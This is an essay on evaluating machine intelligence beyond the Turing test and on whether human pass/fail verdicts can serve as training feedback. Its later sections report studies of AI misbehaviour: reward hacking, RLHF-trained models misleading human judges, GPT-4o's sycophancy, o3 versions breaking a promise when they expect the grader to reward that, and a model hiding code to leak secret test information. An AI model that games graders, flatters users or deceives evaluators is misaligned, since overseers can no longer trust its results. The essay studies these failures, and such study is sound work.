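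Unequal preparation can also favour people. In one experiment, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A test may also allow too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. An experimental model first gave a higher probability to "jars", then switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when researchers let it run more internal steps. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning.

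It can be hard to say which demands are incidental. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting along the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

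These results are a few years old, and today's models may do better, but the disagreement remains. Counting is a distraction when testing whether a model can reason by analogy. But a model with general intelligence should be able to cope with an unfamiliar alphabet, so the failure is some evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

Testers can often find the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time, for example by letting the model use a program to count. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend examining the model's internal processing. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière wants researchers to study mechanisms instead of pursuing high scores. A householder who watches a robot fail to make coffee can do little to isolate the cause or examine the robot's internal processing.

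### Succeeding in an unfamiliar way

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise people who deny that a machine has an ability because it works differently from us. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. A stored list of sums doesn't have this ability, because it can't answer a sum that isn't on the list. Block made a similar distinction when he called his lookup table unintelligent but allowed that Martians could be intelligent.

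Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for in a machine, not as conditions that it must meet. If the definition of an ability includes how human brains carry it out, no computer could ever have that ability, and no experiment would be needed to show it. Somebody might object that human thought is the right yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree only that researchers have to start from human abilities.

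Researchers nevertheless often judge AI by human standards. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles for language that describes models in human terms. They question the assumption, among others, that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks designed for people.

Psychologists already have methods for studying minds that can't take human exams. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. These methods guard against both underestimating and overestimating abilities. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may recognise itself but not care about the mark. Mitchell also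 discusses a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements that its questioners didn't know they were making.

### Theorems and toddlers

Hayes and Ford expected that a machine assembled from AI techniques would be "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others". That is a fair description of AI in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which hardly any adults could have done. The same year, in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' robot simulations, Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly brought a toddler a knife, a mistake nearly all adults would have avoided.

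The comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't show that the model behind the proof would have handed over the knife. The knife may also be a case of auxiliary oversight. The Claude models did well with written versions of the same situations, so they probably had trouble recognising them through the robot's controls. The robot test is therefore a very good way to judge whether the robot is safe in a family kitchen, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model knows that knives are dangerous.

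*From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports that the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths attributes part of this unevenness to training. He says models do better at kinds of task that appeared often in training, and when the right answer resembles common text. This might help to explain the trouble with robots, but it can't fully explain the proof, because nobody had written it before.

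A Turing test would handle both cases badly. Judges would fail a machine that produced the proof on request because it seemed too capable to be human, and they would also fail one that saw nothing wrong with the knife because it didn't seem capable enough.

### In defence of human tasks

Chollet, the designer of ARC, admits that his tests centre on humans and argues that they should. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he says that measuring intelligence makes sense only relative to a stated range of tasks. Human intelligence is specialised, and he accepts that very different kinds could exist and be valuable. But he thinks researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans. He concludes that a human-centred frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

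Legg and Hutter take the opposite view. They criticise IQ tests for covering only the abilities that people think are important for human intelligence, and call universal intelligence "in no way anthropocentric". On practical tests, Chollet has the better case, because somebody has to choose a sample of environments, and even Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine. Defining general intelligence as doing well across many different tasks doesn't settle which tasks to include. Testers can reasonably choose tasks that matter to people, as long as they say so when they report the result.

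The right scope can also depend on what the machine is for. In *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mitchell says a computer searching for discoveries in vast amounts of data might do better with its own way of forming abstractions, while one that drives a car among people needs to understand the world more as they do.

Chollet's argument supports choosing human tasks, but not rewarding human mannerisms. A six-armed robot that makes good coffee has done a human task, and its arms are irrelevant. Chollet sees little value in the Turing test, which he describes in the same article as being about deceiving people.

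### Dropping the comparison with people

Some researchers now want to stop using humans as the standard, and many of them met at a conference at King's College, Cambridge, in October 2025. Forward reports in *Imitation and Intelligence* that Griffiths suggested using human limitations to tell people from machines. For example, people find it harder to name the colour of a printed word than to read the word. A company called Roundtable is trying to identify humans online using such quirks. French suggested a similar test in 1990, based on how people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". Such tests may be good at detecting people, but a machine isn't less intelligent because it can name the colours easily.

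The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the conference that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only trade-offs. She thinks current AI is good at achieving a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play that children use to explore. If she is right, a pass/fail test of general intelligence has nothing to measure. But a machine could still do well at many unfamiliar tasks by combining abilities that trade off against one another, which would make it generally intelligent under a definition based on performance.

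Villegas Moreno and colleagues drew five proposals from the second day. Future tests would measure how a system reaches its answers, how efficiently it learns in unfamiliar environments, whether it works out causes, how it affects people's well-being and safety, and how much energy it uses. The proposals on learning and causes are close to what most people mean by general intelligence. The first proposal would compare a system's response times and errors with normal human ranges. That could reveal a lot, but testers who treated every departure from the human range as a fault would make the mistake that Millière and Rathkopf warn against.

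In *The next Turing tests*, a policy article published in Science in August 2026, Hernández-Orallo, Collins and colleagues propose to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, explains the three standpoints they would use instead. King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025) names everyone who wrote the article except Umang Bhatt among the organisers and speakers.

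| Standpoint | What testers would ask | How it might apply to a coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Does the system have the right strengths and weaknesses for its role? | It must be safe near toddlers but needn't know any Shakespeare |
| Partnership | Does working with it empower people, or make them dependent and less skilled? | A disabled householder may gain independence, while a teenager may never learn to cook |
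| Systemicity | Is its use good for society overall, including in the long run? | The time it saves householders has to be weighed against lost café jobs |

These are sensible questions that a Turing test doesn't answer. Asking them would also remove both biases, since a machine wouldn't have to seem human or be good at everything people are good at.

But the proposal gives up a common scale. If one system suits a hospital and another suits a kitchen, their profiles don't show which is more intelligent, or whether either has general intelligence. Somebody also has to describe a role before testers can check whether a system fits it, whereas general intelligence includes coping with tasks that nobody described in advance. Partnership and systemicity also depend on the machine's surroundings as well as the machine itself. The same robot could help one household and harm another, and a very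 intelligent machine could be bad for society.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would probably accept these losses, because they don't think AI progress runs along a single scale with humans at one point on it. Other people will still need to compare machines with humans. If an employer is thinking of replacing a receptionist with a machine, both the employer and the receptionist will want to know whether it can do the job as well as a person.

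## Can a human verdict serve as training feedback?

A machine that takes a human-judged pass/fail test gets only the verdict, and McPherson doubts that it could improve by taking the test repeatedly. A fail is "a poor signal" because it doesn't show what to change, and a pass comes too late because the machine can already do the task. By contrast, a new receptionist who handles a call badly can ask the manager what went wrong and do better the next day.

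The complaint that failure gives little feedback is fair when the task is hard and the machine gets one attempt. A robot that fails the coffee test may have opened the wrong cupboard, spilled the water or made the coffee too weak, and the verdict is the same in each case. The verdict on a hard task is also easy to predict, so it carries less information. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit if both results are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average if the robot passes once in a hundred attempts.

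The complaint about passes applies only to a machine that always passes. If a robot succeeds one time in ten, a pass shows which attempt is worth repeating. Reinforcement learning depends on this information because it works by making rewarded behaviour more likely.

### When every attempt gets the same verdict

In one common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares the results. With a binary reward, each attempt earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then works out each attempt's advantage:

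$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

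If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups" and notes that they are most common when tasks are very easy or very hard.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

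$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The table gives this chance for groups of eight and sixteen. The last column gives the average number of attempts a model needs to produce at least one success and one failure, using the formula 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

| Success rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 16 | Attempts needed for both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
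| 1% | 8% | 15% | 100 |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 10 |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 100 |

McPherson is therefore nearly right about the top and bottom rows and wrong about the middle ones.

Engineers have found ways to waste less effort on groups of attempts that all pass or all fail. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards any question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and draws new ones until it has a full batch with mixed results. With this filtering, training reached the same performance in less time. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) suggests replacing one of the failures in an all-fail group with a correct answer the model gave to the same question earlier. Neither method helps a machine that has never succeeded, so its builders would have to start it on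 something easier, such as a kitchen with a pod coffee machine already on the counter.

### Learning from right and wrong

The best-known counterexample to McPherson's claim is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a program checked the model's final answers to maths problems against the known answers and ran its code on prepared test cases. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither reward identified the faulty step in a wrong solution.

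Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the training did not directly reward those habits.

The starting figure of 15.6 per cent matters because it shows that the model could already solve some questions. A model with that chance of success on every question would produce a mixed group of 16 attempts about 93 per cent of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the model probably failed all 16 attempts at some of them. If DeepSeek had trained it only on one problem that it never solved, the model would have learned nothing from five million verdicts.

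Binary rewards can therefore work very well when there are many tasks and the machine sometimes succeeds. The coffee test and the Turing test each have only one task, and for decades nearly every machine would have failed it.

### Adding a human judge

The verdicts on DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts came from software. A person spending five minutes on each attempt, as a judge might in a Turing test, would have needed more than 200 years of full-time work.

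People also make mistakes, and these do the most harm when success is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and its judge passes 90 per cent of the good attempts and 10 per cent of the bad ones. About 92 per cent of the passes will then be mistakes, so although the groups will now provide a training signal, most of it will be wrong. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, but if the judge always makes the same mistake, the robot will learn to exploit it.

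Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a practical way to reduce the human judging needed to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Every so often, a person watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A typical choice took three to five seconds.

A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score, *R*, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

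$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance that a person will prefer the first is 73 per cent. This is the chess-rating formula in different units. The researchers fitted the reward model to people's choices, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that a person had answered at random. The main system then trained on the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1 per cent of what it did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although it isn't clear how anyone would write a rule for a good backflip.

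This method also helps when every attempt in a group gets the same verdict. If a robot falls over in all eight attempts at a backflip, a pass/fail judge fails all eight, but a person comparing two of them can usually see which came closer. The reward model can then give the eight failures different scores. Human judgement can therefore be good training feedback, but here it took the form of comparisons that the reward model turned into graded scores.

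Because the reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, the system may find behaviour that scores well but that no person would like. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by collecting new comparisons throughout training, so that people could mark down such behaviour as it appeared.

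DeepSeek was more cautious. It used no reward models for maths and code, because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. For general helpfulness it used one trained on 66,000 comparisons, but another DeepSeek model had judged them. The company added preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

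### Learning to win approval

New human comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people like, but not the mistakes people make when judging the work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people more likely to approve work that is wrong. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models based on human judgements, a general one and one made for the task. For the programs, the reward checked only the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators' habits.

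They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge work the models produced before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per answer, the programmers had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
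| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating the trained model's programs than the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator thought to write. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being right, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

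However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious problem with the passage results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training software cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were never given the passages, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. As a result, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and could learn only to sound convincing.

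Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

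The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give the model and the reward model the information they need. It is better evidence about what happens when a judge can't check the work, as in many human-judged tests. A judge in a Turing test, for example, can't find out whether a contestant grew up in Leeds.

A larger example came from a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are human pass/fail verdicts on single replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began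 to withdraw the update within four days.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give one to a reply that is correct or to one that agrees with them.

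Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what models learn about the grader itself, though their graders were automated rather than human. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

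Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed would earn a reward. The researchers found a similar change in a test about falsifying reports. In tests of harmless differences in coding style, the later versions also followed the grader more, but on some tasks the change was small or uncertain.

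This doesn't prove that a model would treat a human judge the same way, but a human verdict creates the same incentive if it decides the reward. A model that keeps promises only because it expects graders to reward honesty will do well in any honesty test with such a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that its score will look just like that of a reliably honest model.

### Prizes as feedback for researchers

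Verdicts can also guide the people who build machines, and a prize is meant to do this. In his account of the first Loebner contest, Shieber argued that a prize works only if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond current technology.

His model was the Kremer prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Nobody was actively trying to build one, but the science already existed. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977, when its rivals were also flying substantial distances. Nobody ever won an earlier prize, offered by a Paris newspaper, because the task was too hard. It required a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a winning flight covered one metre at a height of ten centimetres.

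Shieber put the Loebner Prize in the second group. He imagined an annual contest for human-powered flight, starting in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, so the next year everyone brings bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers announce little progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. In the real contest, Joseph Weintraub's whimsical program won again in 1992 with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

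The Loebner organisers avoided the problem of silent groups by ranking the programs and giving an award every year. A National Academies Press book on prizes calls this a "best-entry" contest, as opposed to one that stays open until somebody reaches a set goal. Entrants can see from a ranking who did best even when everyone fails. But when all the entrants are very far from the goal, the best one may be ahead only because it has better tricks, and the ranking then encourages more tricks.

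Hugh Loebner, who founded the prize, replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without formally trying it. The contest did help with this by revealing how judges go wrong. Later events support Shieber on the separate question of whether it could guide people who build intelligent machines. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that almost no AI research was aimed at passing the test, and the language models that eventually passed came out of research on predicting text.

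Shieber wanted to replace the contest with an occasional award for important discoveries, even ones that wouldn't help a program in that year's Turing test. The award would still depend on human judgement, but the judges would be experts assessing an idea, and a separate committee of specialists would check the results before the judges saw them.

By Shieber's standard, the coffee test would make a much better prize now than when Wozniak described it. Robots can already do several parts of it, and one completes other chores in just over half of its attempts in unfamiliar homes, so a contest would produce both successes and failures. But Shieber's other worry still applies. In a series of US government contests for programs that extract information from text, entrants gradually gave up sophisticated language processing for simpler methods, such as spotting keywords, because those suited the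 narrow task. Teams competing for a coffee prize would have the same reason to build a robot that only makes coffee.

### Can the same test still measure ability?

A pass is weaker evidence of ability once builders have trained a machine on the test's verdicts. The programming results from Wen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much weaker. Evaluators approved 29.6 per cent of faulty programs before the training and 47.9 per cent afterwards. If they approved 80 per cent of correct programs both times, approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 2.7 before the training and 1.7 afterwards.

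Announcing only the best of several results, as Eugene Goostman's organisers did, can have a similar effect without any training. If a company tries 20 versions of a chatbot in 100 three-party games each, and every version has a true win rate of 50 per cent, the best result will be about 59 per cent on average. The company can fix this by choosing a version and then testing it in new games. Jones and Bergen did this after a preliminary search for a good persona prompt, so the search doesn't make their later win rates misleading.

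New judges can be a remedy only if they judge differently from the old ones. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the trained models misled judges who had not supplied the training feedback. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o. Before releasing an update, it tried the new version on a small group of users, partly by counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. The users in the trial were new, but they judged in much the same way as the users whose ratings had helped to train the model.

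Judges held back for the final test should therefore have more time or better information than those who provide training feedback. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had agreed on the answers to the questions about passages. Such careful judging is too expensive for millions of training attempts, but organisers could afford it for a few hundred. If quick judges approve more and more of a machine's work while careful judges find no improvement, the machine has learned to persuade the quick judges.

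A robot that has learned to please one householder may have learned only that person's taste, or only how to make coffee. Organisers can test these possibilities separately by changing either the householder or the task while keeping the other the same.

| Final test | What a much lower pass rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same task, new judges of the same kind | The machine learned the first judges' tastes |
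| Same task, judges who can check more | It learned to hide faults |
| New tasks, same judges | It learned the task, not a general ability |

Another reason McPherson favours unseen tasks is that a machine can try several approaches during the test and show how well it learns. A judge could allow this too, by letting a robot make tea three times in an unfamiliar kitchen and telling it each time what was wrong with the tea.

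Even new tasks and better judges wouldn't expose a model that behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Organisers would have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or observe it when it doesn't think anyone is grading it. That is getting harder, because models often recognise tests. Organisers also need to hide secret test material from the model as well as from its builders, because the model may find it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests.
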